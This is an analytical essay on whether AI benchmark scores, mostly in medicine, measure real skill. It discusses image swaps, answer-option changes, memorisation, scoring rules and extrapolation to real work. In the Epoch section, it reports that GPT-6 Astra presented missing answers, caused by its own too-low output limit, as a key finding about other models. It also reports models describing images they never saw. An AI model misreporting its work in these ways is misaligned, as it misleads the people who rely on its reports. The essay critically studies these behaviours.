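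In their better test, they swapped in another patient's X-ray and kept the question the same. The correct answer about the condition was the same for the new patient in one swap and the opposite in the other. A system that reads the X-ray should keep its answer after the first swap and reverse it after the second. A system that ignores the X-ray will keep its answer both times, and an erratic one will change its answer about equally often after either swap.

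Lotfinia and colleagues found all three patterns among eight freely downloadable systems. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to everything. Mistral Small changed 15% of its correct answers when the true answer reversed and 14% when it didn't, so its answers weren't following the disease. Four systems, one of them a simple classifier that sees only images, reversed 48–60% of their correct answers when they should have and 18–26% when they shouldn't. So they do use the X-ray, but about half of their correct answers would have been the same for a patient with the opposite condition. (The two X-rays also differ in other ways, such as tubes and pacemakers, so a system that follows the swap may be following those.)

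In the same study, a system outscored experts without using the evidence. Three board-certified radiologists read 80 X-rays, all of which showed the condition in the question, and scored 81%, 74% and 59%. LLaVA-Med scored 100%, and a text-only model scored 84%. On a second set of 200 X-rays, half of which showed the condition, two of the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. Anyone who saw only the first comparison would have drawn the wrong conclusion about who could read an X-ray. The eight systems included a newer version of MedGemma, whose predecessor had outscored the residents on ReXVQA. ReXVQA had different questions and human readers, so the new result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, but it is a reason to doubt it.

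Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the disease. The four systems changed only 6–34% of their correct answers. The two radiologists changed 38% and 13% of theirs, presumably because the rest of the X-ray often contained enough evidence. Without the human comparison, a researcher might have faulted the systems for keeping most of their answers, which competent radiologists also did.

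Gu and colleagues made a similar swap on 40 questions, choosing a new image that made one of the wrong options right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. If it had ignored the new images and repeated its old answers, it could have scored at most 16.7%, so it evidently changed many answers to suit the new images, though it failed to change a good number that it should have. Gu and colleagues read the fall as a sign of brittle shortcuts, but GPT-5 used the images more than that suggests.

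Most of the above-expert results in medicine come from written cases, which have no image to remove, so the equivalent check is to delete or reverse a decisive finding. The Boston emergency comparison contains a rough version of this check, because o1 did better at admission, when the records were fuller, than at triage. It must have used some of what the staff added, although that may have included the emergency doctor's own suspicions. *MedBench v5* (2026) tests this more deliberately by leaving information out of a case, inserting a contradiction or delaying a piece of evidence, then checking several steps of the model's work separately. Performance fell most on spotting contradictions and revising the diagnosis. The final answer could still appear well grounded in the evidence after those earlier steps had gone wrong, so a marker who saw only that answer might have missed the errors.

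### Changing the answer options

The options in a text question can also give away the answer. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" in multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. A model that works out the answer should recognise that it is missing and choose the new option, but a model that picks out a familiar phrase would no longer find it.

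All six models that Bedi and colleagues tested did worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Both were trained to reason at length before answering. Llama 3.3, which was not trained this way, fell from 55 to 29. The researchers concluded that the models were more brittle than their scores suggested, which seems fair for Llama.

Bedi and colleagues' stronger premise, that a model that truly reasons should lose no marks on the altered questions, goes too far. A candidate only has to find the best option in the original question, but in the altered one they have to be sure that every remaining option is wrong, including one that a reasonable doctor might defend. A medical student with partial knowledge would probably lose marks too. Bedi and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how much of the loss is specific to models. The six models they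 tested are also well behind the best systems of 2026.

Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options in each of their 175 image questions with options from unrelated questions. With the image, GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as one would expect when the wrong options are obviously wrong. Without the image, its score fell from 37.7% to 20%, the same as guessing. So its earlier advantage over guessing without the image came either from how the original options fit together or from having seen that set of options before, but the study can't distinguish between the two.

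With the answer options shuffled, GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right without the image and eight more right with it, and chance could account for either change. Rewording the question has sometimes had a larger effect. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase image questions without changing their meaning. For some questions, the paraphrase changed whether a model reported that it had no image or answered as though it had one. A large change after a rewording that preserves the meaning is good evidence that the wording matters more than it should. A stable answer is weaker evidence of skill, because a model may still rely on a memorised fact or a strong cue after the question is paraphrased.

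### Memorised questions

The answers to many public tests end up in models' training text. The usual check, which Brodeur and colleagues ran on o1-preview, compares scores on questions from before and after a model's training cutoff. If a share m of the old questions is memorised and always answered correctly, and the model's real success rate is s on everything else, then

score on old questions = m + (1 − m)s

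and the score on new questions is s. A model that has memorised half the old questions and can solve 60% of new ones will score 80% on the old set.

By this formula, even a small gap can imply a lot of memorisation when scores are high. o1-preview scored 6.3 percentage points higher on the older New England Journal cases than on the newer ones. If memorisation explained the whole difference, the model would have memorised nearly a quarter of the older cases (0.063 ÷ 0.265, where 0.265 is the share of newer cases it missed). There were too few newer cases to rule out either no memorisation or much more than that. The comparison also assumes that old and new questions are equally hard, which an exam board may try to ensure but a journal that picks interesting cases does not.

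Pooling results from different years loses this information. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exams of 2019 and 2025. The 2019 exam had been public for years, so the combined scores don't distinguish medical knowledge from familiarity with the exam.

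Testing a model on new questions can show whether it memorised the old answers, but not whether it relies on cues that the old and new questions share. The small text-only model is the clearest example. It was released months before ReXVQA existed, and Asadi and colleagues tested it on questions outside its practice set, so it is very unlikely to have memorised the answers. Yet it passed without seeing the X-rays. Even if a benchmark's questions are kept secret, they may all be written in a style that gives the answers away. Asadi and colleagues also found that naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two medical and scientific tests, which suggests that the model had learned something about the style of each.

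### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before or along with the answer, and reading it seems like the obvious way to find out how they reached that answer. Researchers studying clinical reasoning did much the same when they had doctors think aloud.

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions that refer to an image and gave them to AI models without the image. The leading models described the missing image in confident detail more than 60% of the time on average, which the researchers call a mirage. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide that didn't exist, GPT-5 reported kidney and described its filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle with branching fibres. Either description would have seemed like careful observation if there had been a slide.

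The small text-only model could also produce such explanations. According to Asadi and colleagues, some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations, which they describe as written by people. But GPT-4o had generated the reference explanations along with the questions, so the comparison shows one language model imitating another. This is still a problem for anyone who hopes to certify a model by reading its explanations, because the text-only model described X-rays it could not have seen.

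Written reasoning is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Gu and colleagues read models' explanations by hand and found correct answers supported by features that weren't in the image, and wrong first impressions that further reasoning only reinforced. If an explanation cites a nonexistent shadow on the lung, that is good evidence that something went wrong, even if the diagnosis is right. But an accurate explanation is only weak evidence that the model used the findings it describes, unless changing those findings also changes the answer.

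Ben-Levi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models to distinguish answers that probably relied on the image from answers that probably didn't. Given a matched pair of answers to the same question, the best classifiers told them apart about 97% of the time on VQA-RAD and 71–76% of the time on MedXpertQA. The researchers suspect that a model can answer without the image in two ways, either by following the text or by building a false image internally and answering from that. Removing cues from the wording would help only with the first.

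The weak point is how they decided which answers had relied on the image. They counted an answer as image-free if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image. But a model that would answer "pneumonia" from the question alone might also identify pneumonia from the X-ray when given it. Its answer would count as image-free even though the model had read the X-ray correctly.

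## Whether the scoring rewards skill or answering style

A model can take account of every finding in a case and still gain or lose marks for how strongly it states its conclusion. Some test takers treat every clue as decisive, and others hedge. These habits are answering styles, and a scoring rule can reward either one even in someone who knows no medicine. A rule that does this contains an irrelevant cue, just as a badly written answer option does.

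The script concordance test, which Chumley suggested pairing with patient interviews, is the clearest case. AI systems outscored doctors on most of the medical tests described so far, but they trailed senior doctors on this one. Anyone who uses that result to question the high scores elsewhere should examine this test just as closely.

### Marks for agreeing with a panel

Each question describes a patient, proposes a hypothesis and adds a new finding. For example, a woman is short of breath, and her doctor suspects a blood clot in the lungs. She then mentions that she flew home from Australia yesterday. The test taker marks how the finding changes the hypothesis on a five-point scale. On the scale described in *The script concordance test* (Custers, 2018), −2 means that the finding rules out the hypothesis or almost does, 0 that it makes no difference, and +2 that the hypothesis is now certain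 or nearly so. The test taker doesn't have to think of the clot or ask about the flight, because the question supplies both. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) presents the test as a way to probe one step in clinical reasoning, interpreting data.

The test is meant for ambiguous situations, where doctors may reasonably disagree, so the answer key comes from a panel of experts who take the test first. An answer earns

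credit = (experts who gave that answer) ÷ (experts who gave the most popular answer)

In a published example, five of ten experts choose +1, four choose +2 and one chooses 0. The most common answer, +1, earns 1.0, +2 earns 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, 0 earns 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, and the negative answers earn nothing.

This rule rewards agreement with doctors, even when the doctors are wrong. Fournier and colleagues openly assume that close agreement with the panel reflects the best use of the information. A test of diagnosis can be scored against the patient's eventual diagnosis, even if every doctor missed it, but a concordance test has no such outcome to check the panel's answers against. A test taker with better judgement than the panel would lose marks wherever the two differed.

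The rule also lets a test-taker outscore the experts without having better judgement. Scored against their own answer key, the ten experts in the example average (1 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 10 = 0.84, while someone who gave the most popular answer would get 1.0. A language model learns by predicting what people write, so it might arrive at that answer without weighing the finding much. Predicting what most doctors would say is still useful, and a panel's most popular answer is probably better than a typical member's.

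### Why marking the midpoint pays

In 2011, Stuart Lubarsky of McGill University and colleagues reviewed the published validity evidence for the test. Scores rose with training, which is the usual known-groups evidence. There was much less evidence about response process, and the reviewers judged it largely theoretical. The theory is that doctors store what they know about a disease as a "script", a set of expectations about who gets it and what it looks like, and check each new finding against it. Even if doctors do this on the ward, a candidate answering on a five-point scale may be doing something else, such as avoiding the ends of the scale.

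Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, reanalysed the results of an earlier sitting and found that candidates could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing the ends of the scale, −2 and +2. A candidate who marked 0 for every question, without reading any of them or knowing any medicine, would have outscored most of the people who used the scale as intended.

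Lineberry and colleagues blame the way test makers select questions, combined with a statistical quirk of the scale. Test makers leave out findings that plainly settle the matter, since the test is meant to cover ambiguous situations. The panel's most common answer is therefore seldom at either end of the scale. Experts disagree, so their other answers spread out around the most common one. When that answer is +1 or −1, some experts choose 0, so the midpoint earns partial credit from both sides. Because +2 is at the end of the scale, it can earn partial credit from only one side.

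An invented test with ten experts and five questions shows how large the effect can be. The table gives the number of experts who chose each answer. The most popular answer to each question has five votes, so each vote is worth 0.2. Question E is the published example.

| Question | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
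| D | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Average credit | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Here is how some test takers would do:

| Test taker | Answers to A–E | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser | random | 40% on average |
| Midpoint marker | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 60% |
| Bold | +2, −2, +2, −2, +2 | 44% |
| Cautious | +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 | 88% |
| Average panel member | | 82% |

The bold and cautious test takers know the same things. Both can tell which way the findings point in questions B to E, and both are wrong about question A, where half the panel thinks the finding makes no difference. But the cautious test taker scores twice as high as the bold one, and outscores the average expert without ever judging how strong a finding is. The bold test taker barely beats the guesser and does much worse than the midpoint marker, who hasn't read the questions.

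This could also explain why scores rise with training. If students tended to answer boldly and experienced doctors cautiously, the doctors would score higher even if both groups knew equally well which way each finding pointed. Caution may itself be part of expertise, since doctors learn over the years that few findings are decisive. But a student could learn in five minutes to avoid the ends of the scale, and would then earn many of the same marks.

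Lineberry and colleagues also objected that partial credit makes the key logically inconsistent. Suppose five of ten experts answer −1, meaning that a finding makes the hypothesis less likely, and the other five answer +1, meaning that it makes the hypothesis more likely. Both answers then earn full marks although they contradict each other, and 0, the compromise between them, earns nothing.

The other objection was that supporters of the test had relied on coefficient alpha to show its reliability. Alpha rises when people who do well on some questions also do well on the others. Supporters had generally not checked whether a different panel would produce similar scores, or whether a candidate would get a similar score on another day. A consistent answering style could even raise alpha, because a candidate who avoids the extremes gains on many questions.

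The choice of panel matters most when the panel is small. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark of emergency cases for language models, adapts the format with a panel of just three emergency physicians, because the work needs specialists and takes a lot of their time. If three of the ten experts in the published example were picked at random, the usual rule would make +1 the best answer half of the time and +2 a third of the time. In the remaining sixth, all three would disagree, and 0, +1 and +2 would each earn full marks.

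Lineberry and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend this kind of scoring, and the argument continued for years. In *Script concordance tests*, a 2014 letter to the same journal, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage maintained that strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (2018), Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues calculated that a random guesser would have scored about two standard deviations below the real candidates' average on three published tests, so the scoring does penalize guessing. This is only partly reassuring, because the way to exploit the scoring is to avoid −2 and +2, which a random guesser picks two times in five.

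Custers, commenting on that study, described the worry as candidates strategically picking options to inflate their scores instead of using their knowledge. The rule can affect a model's score even without such a strategy, because training may leave the model with a habit of giving definite answers, which lowers its score, or of hedging, which raises it.

### Language models on the test

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues built a benchmark of 750 script concordance questions from ten datasets covering several countries and specialties. Nine of the datasets had not been released before, so the models are unlikely to have memorised many of the answers. The researchers compared the models' responses with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians.

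In the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o scored highest with 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 58.8%, o1-preview with 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 54.4%. The models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

The version published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025 covers ten models and reaches the same conclusion about doctors. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%.

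Brodeur and colleagues found o1-preview far ahead of physicians on decisions about what to do next for a patient, but here it trailed both the senior doctors and the older GPT-4o. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering, and PcMED Project suggests that such training may make a model less flexible when a case is uncertain. The scores support this idea only weakly. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reason at length, did worse than GPT-4o, but o3 reasons at length too and came first.

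McCoy and colleagues also found that the models chose the extremes of the scale too often, especially the models trained to reason, and often gave weight to findings that should have made no difference. The researchers called this "striking overconfidence". ICT Health's *Study* (2025), a news report on the published version, adds that the models produced justifications for irrelevant details that experienced clinicians quickly ignore.

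Under the usual scoring, a model that overuses −2 and +2 will tend to lose marks even if it knows as well as an attending physician whether each finding makes the hypothesis more or less likely. Some of the gap between the models and senior doctors may therefore reflect answering style, much as experienced physicians lost marks on interview checklists for asking fewer questions. Some of it may even come from interpreting the scale differently. A model might take +2 to mean "strongly supports the hypothesis" and choose it for a finding that raises the probability of a clot from 30% to 70%. A doctor with the same estimate, who remembered that +2 means nearly certain, would mark +1.

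But overconfidence may be the very fault the test should catch. A doctor who treats a long flight as near proof of a clot could start a risky treatment and stop looking for pneumonia. Mistaking an irrelevant detail for evidence is even harder to excuse as style, because the model is wrong about whether the detail matters at all. The models' failures on questions with irrelevant details are better evidence of weak reasoning than the marks they lost by answering +2 instead of +1.

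Answering style could just as easily raise a model's score above the experts'. To correct the overconfidence, a developer could train a model to hedge. Its score would probably rise, perhaps past the attending physicians', even if it understood the findings no better. Unless someone first separated reasoning from style, that high score would be no better a measure of clinical reasoning than the current low scores are. News reports might still say that AI had overtaken doctors at reasoning under uncertainty.

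The models McCoy tested are also old by late 2026 standards. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 750 questions, one of 30 medical benchmarks they used. They ranked the models by how often each outscored the others, which doesn't show whether any of them has caught up with senior doctors.

Warner and colleagues had a cruder problem with answering style in their multiple-choice tests. Their early automatic marking rejected some correct choices because the models hadn't written them in the requested form. Small models and medical models made this mistake most often, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the instructions asked for a short answer. The team then wrote a more tolerant marking program, but it still gives no credit for the wrong letter followed by the right text, whereas a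 human examiner might well ask which one the candidate meant.

The choice of scoring rule affects results on other exams too. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares nine scoring rules for multiple-choice tests. On SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5.2 ranked from third to 22nd depending on the rule, while GPT-5 came first under all nine. A quirk of one rule could explain GPT-5.2's third place, but probably not GPT-5's lead.

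### Changing the rule and keeping the answers

Researchers can measure how much of a model's score depends on answering style by rescoring the same answers under a different rule, much as they can test whether it used an X-ray by taking the X-ray away. McCoy's benchmark is public, so this would take little work.

The easiest step is to calculate the score for marking 0, the midpoint, on every question, which requires only the panel's answers. Any report of scores on this test should include that figure. If marking 0 throughout earned 60% on McCoy's questions, as it does on the invented panel, GPT-4o's 63.9% would be a poor result. If it earned 35%, the same score would show that GPT-4o had made good use of the information in the cases.

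Researchers could then rescore everyone for direction alone. A test taker would get a mark for agreeing with the panel's most popular answer on whether a finding supports the hypothesis, counts against it, or does neither. On the invented panel, the bold and cautious test takers would both score 80%, and the midpoint marker would drop to 20%. If the models caught up with the attending physicians under this rule, their use of the extremes would explain most of the original gap. If they stayed behind, they would be misjudging which findings matter or which way they point. The models would probably still do badly on the irrelevant details, because this rule also penalises mistakes on those.

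Scoring only the direction of each answer ignores how strong a finding is, and judging strength is part of the skill. A second rescoring keeps the five-point scale but corrects for each test taker's habits. Researchers would use half of the questions to learn what a model's answers usually correspond to on the panel's scale. For example, its +2 might usually go with the panel's +1. They would then convert its answers on the other half to the panel's scale and score them as usual. The doctors would need the same correction, since some of them overuse the extremes too.

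This correction still wouldn't show whether the model can tell strong findings from weak ones. If it turned every +2 into +1 and every −2 into −1, the bold test taker's score would rise from 44% to 88%, even though they treat all findings as equally strong. The usual scoring is not very sensitive to this ability, so researchers would have to change the questions as well.

To test whether the scale is confusing the model, researchers could give examples of what counts as +2, or print the scale from +2 down to −2. If the model's judgements changed when the scale was reversed, it would be responding partly to the layout. On a different medical benchmark with 100 questions, Warner and colleagues found that Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points across runs when they shuffled the answer options, but by only two when the order stayed the same.

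Pairs of findings would test more directly how well a model judges the strength of evidence. For the woman who is short of breath, a tester could ask for the probability of a clot before and after the model learns about her long flight, then do the same in a separate run with a scan that shows a clot instead of the flight. A model that weighs evidence well should raise its estimate a little for the flight and a great deal for the scan. A general habit of boldness would raise both estimates, so it couldn't explain why one rises much further. This check doesn't need a panel, because no expert would dispute that a clot on a scan is stronger evidence than a long flight.

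## Whether a higher score predicts better work outside the test

Extrapolation, the step in Kane's scheme from a test to the work it stands for, can fail even when the score doesn't depend on cues in the questions, the marking is fair, and the result repeats on new questions of the same kind. For example, a model could weigh the long flight and the scan exactly as a good doctor would and still be no help to the woman who is short of breath, because in a clinic somebody first has to find out that she flew.

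### What exam scores predict in doctors

Exam scores partly predict how well doctors treat patients. In *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*, Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) matched the exam scores of 2,525 doctors in Pennsylvania with 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure. After they adjusted for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals, an extra 20 points or so on the exam (about one standard deviation) was associated with 4% lower mortality. If 50 patients in 1,000 would otherwise have died, that is two fewer deaths.

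In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among newly trained hospital doctors. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during residency did not predict deaths.

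That might seem to make the exam more important than the supervised training. But every doctor in these studies had to complete a residency before practising independently, so neither study could compare doctors who had that training with people who had only passed the exam. An invented formula shows the difficulty. Let

Quality of work = 0.5E + 40T

where E is an exam score out of 100 and T is 1 for someone with supervised training and 0 for someone without it. Researchers who study only trained doctors will find that quality equals 40 + 0.5E. They will correctly conclude that better exam scores go with better care. If they apply their formula to a model that scores 90, they will predict a quality of 85. If the model has nothing equivalent to the training, the true figure is 45, which is what the formula gives for a doctor who scored 10.

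A real model's T needn't be zero. Its training text includes case reports and doctors' accounts of their mistakes, and developers also train models on long tasks with tools. The model may also have strengths that no residency teaches. Researchers can't tell from the studies of doctors how much any of this makes up for the model's lack of experience on the wards, so they have to observe the model at work.

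### Two models with about the same benchmark score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six leading models each had one attempt, without human help, at each of 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get.

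*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how Epoch graded AI models' output against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. The score is the share of requirements a model met, and at 100%, Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

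In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

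A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still almost never produce acceptable work. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. At 97% per requirement, it would meet them all slightly more than half the time. So a model could go from failing nearly every task to passing more than half of them while its average score rises by only 15 points. This had already happened with basic chart-making by October, when Epoch dropped it from the study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

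The failures suggest what benchmarks leave out. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Exam candidates rarely have the chance to make this mistake, because the examiner has already checked that the questions work. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason to have people do the grading.

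The index did predict some of the results. In October the open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even on well-defined tasks that the leading closed models did fairly well. Claude Fable scored 166 on the index in October, and its later version, Fable 5.2, scored 174 according to the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Its average on the work tasks rose by 17 points. OpenAI's Astra also rose on the index, from 169 to roughly Fable's level, but its average on the tasks stayed at 65%. If Epoch kept the tasks and grading the same in both rounds, similar rises on the index came with a big improvement on the tasks for Fable and none for Astra.

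With about a dozen tasks and one attempt at each, a few lucky or unlucky attempts could account for part of the 17 points. The order could also depend on the kind of work Epoch does. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, though they thought the model was bad at software engineering. An employer choosing between the two models would learn more from a trial on its own tasks than from either ranking.

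### Predicting one benchmark from another

A much larger comparison is more favorable to benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard with 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each of which is one model at one effort setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or work with software tools, and the rest cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. The work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other, and they did not form a separate factor.

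Zhu then hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, using the 96 configurations with scores on all 12. Describing each model by three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than using one general factor. It reduced squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the scores' total variance is 1, but three factors did worse than one when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. So a general score contains most of the information in academic tests that helps predict the work benchmarks, and a more detailed profile may add a little.

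A lot of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Newer models tend to do better on everything, much as older children do better than younger ones at both reading and arithmetic. The agreement therefore helps predict whether this year's models will outdo last year's at work, but it doesn't help in choosing between two models from the same month.

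Even when two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79, models with the same score on one can differ widely on the other. If both benchmarks' scores follow bell curves, two models that tie on the first will typically differ on the second by about 61% as much as two models picked at random (√(1 − 0.79²) ≈ 0.61). A combined index should predict better than a single benchmark, but the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is not very surprising even if benchmarks predict work reasonably well overall.

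The work benchmarks are tests too. The best known of Zhu's four is GDPval, which OpenAI designed around tasks from 44 occupations. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, the tasks take professionals about a day but are self-contained, with no messy set of files and people to deal with. Of the three benchmarks Epoch reviewed, GDPval was the closest to saturation, the point at which the best models score near the top of the scale.

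The Remote Labor Index, another of the three, uses 240 real freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and web applications. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and that the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5.

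Models may do worse on the freelance projects than on GDPval because they are worse at design, rather than because the freelance projects are real work and GDPval's tasks are imitations. The freelance projects mostly need visual output, whereas GDPval is mostly research and writing. The low freelance scores also may not last. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

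### Medical cases in stages

In medicine, a model's score can change a lot between the beginning and the end of a case. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (JAMA Network Open, April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues gave 21 models 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models first read the patient's story and picked the differential diagnosis from a list of options. They then chose tests, gave a final diagnosis and planned treatment, receiving more information at each step.

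Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, says in the press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper says only that failure rates on the differential "often" exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues concluded that the models settle on one answer too early, when a doctor would keep several possibilities open.

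The scoring exaggerates this contrast. The models had to select all the answers that applied, and a response failed if it missed a correct option or included a wrong one. If a question lists ten conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. The models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, and in the paper's statistical model, accuracy on the differential was about 21 points below accuracy on the final diagnosis. That is still a real weakness, but a much smaller one than it appears from the headline figures. A model can also fail by choosing too many conditions, which would be the opposite of settling too early.

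Rao and colleagues did not test doctors, so we don't know how often a specialist would match the answer key exactly. They also left reasoning off in models where it was optional. That probably lowered those models' scores somewhat, since the models built for reasoning had higher combined scores than the others. The 21 models range from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Even the newest are about a year old by December 2026.

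The study does show why a high score at the end of a case may not carry over to a clinic. A model that missed the right condition at the first step was still given the laboratory results at the next one. In a clinic, a doctor who never thinks of a blood clot may never order the scan that would show it, and would then get the final diagnosis wrong too. But MAI-DxO had to request its own information and still solved far more cases than the physicians did.

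How models compare with experts can change even within one exam. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compared language models with two physicians on an exam in prenatal diagnosis. On questions that mostly tested recall, the models did at least as well as both physicians, and ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right. On questions about whole cases, which require combining the history, the stage of pregnancy and the test results, even the best model was up to 25 points behind the senior physician. There was only one senior physician, and another might have scored much lower. Still, the models' drop between the two kinds of question suggests that recall scores may not predict how well a model handles patients.

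Alaa and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that researchers should check exam-style benchmarks against real clinical data before treating them as measures of medical ability. They did this for popular benchmarks in a small proof of concept and reported significant gaps. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, cite them as showing that high benchmark scores do not predict real-world performance. That claim is too strong for a proof of concept, but the results do shift the burden of proof to people who use exam scores to make claims about patient care.

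Thellmann and colleagues studied a more modest extrapolation, from translated tests to tests written in the local language. Across 29 models, scores on a Swedish translation of MMLU clearly helped to predict results on Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, even after accounting for model size and general ability in Swedish. The scores did not significantly improve predictions for questions about Swedish people and events, though those questions also had a different format. This fits the medical results, where a test also predicted best when the target needed the same knowledge in a similar form.

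### Helping someone else do the work

A model can do well by itself and still be of little use to the person it is helping. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by a different Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not significant. With so few finishing in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The result is compatible with Justen's finding that models outscore expert virologists on written questions, because the trial measured how much models helped people, which also depends on whether a novice asks the right question and has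 steady hands. The trial is weak evidence about what a model could do if it controlled the equipment, or about the models of late 2026.

### When high scores carried over

The best evidence that an above-expert score can carry over to practice comes from breast cancer screening. In *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2019), Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues compared a commercial AI system with 101 radiologists on 2,652 past examinations. The system was better than about 61% of the radiologists at distinguishing cancers from healthy breasts. The margin was narrow, but the study included far more specialists than most later studies of language models, and they were working in their own field.

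MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden, then tested a later version of the system. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other, the AI rated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the usual group, and that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

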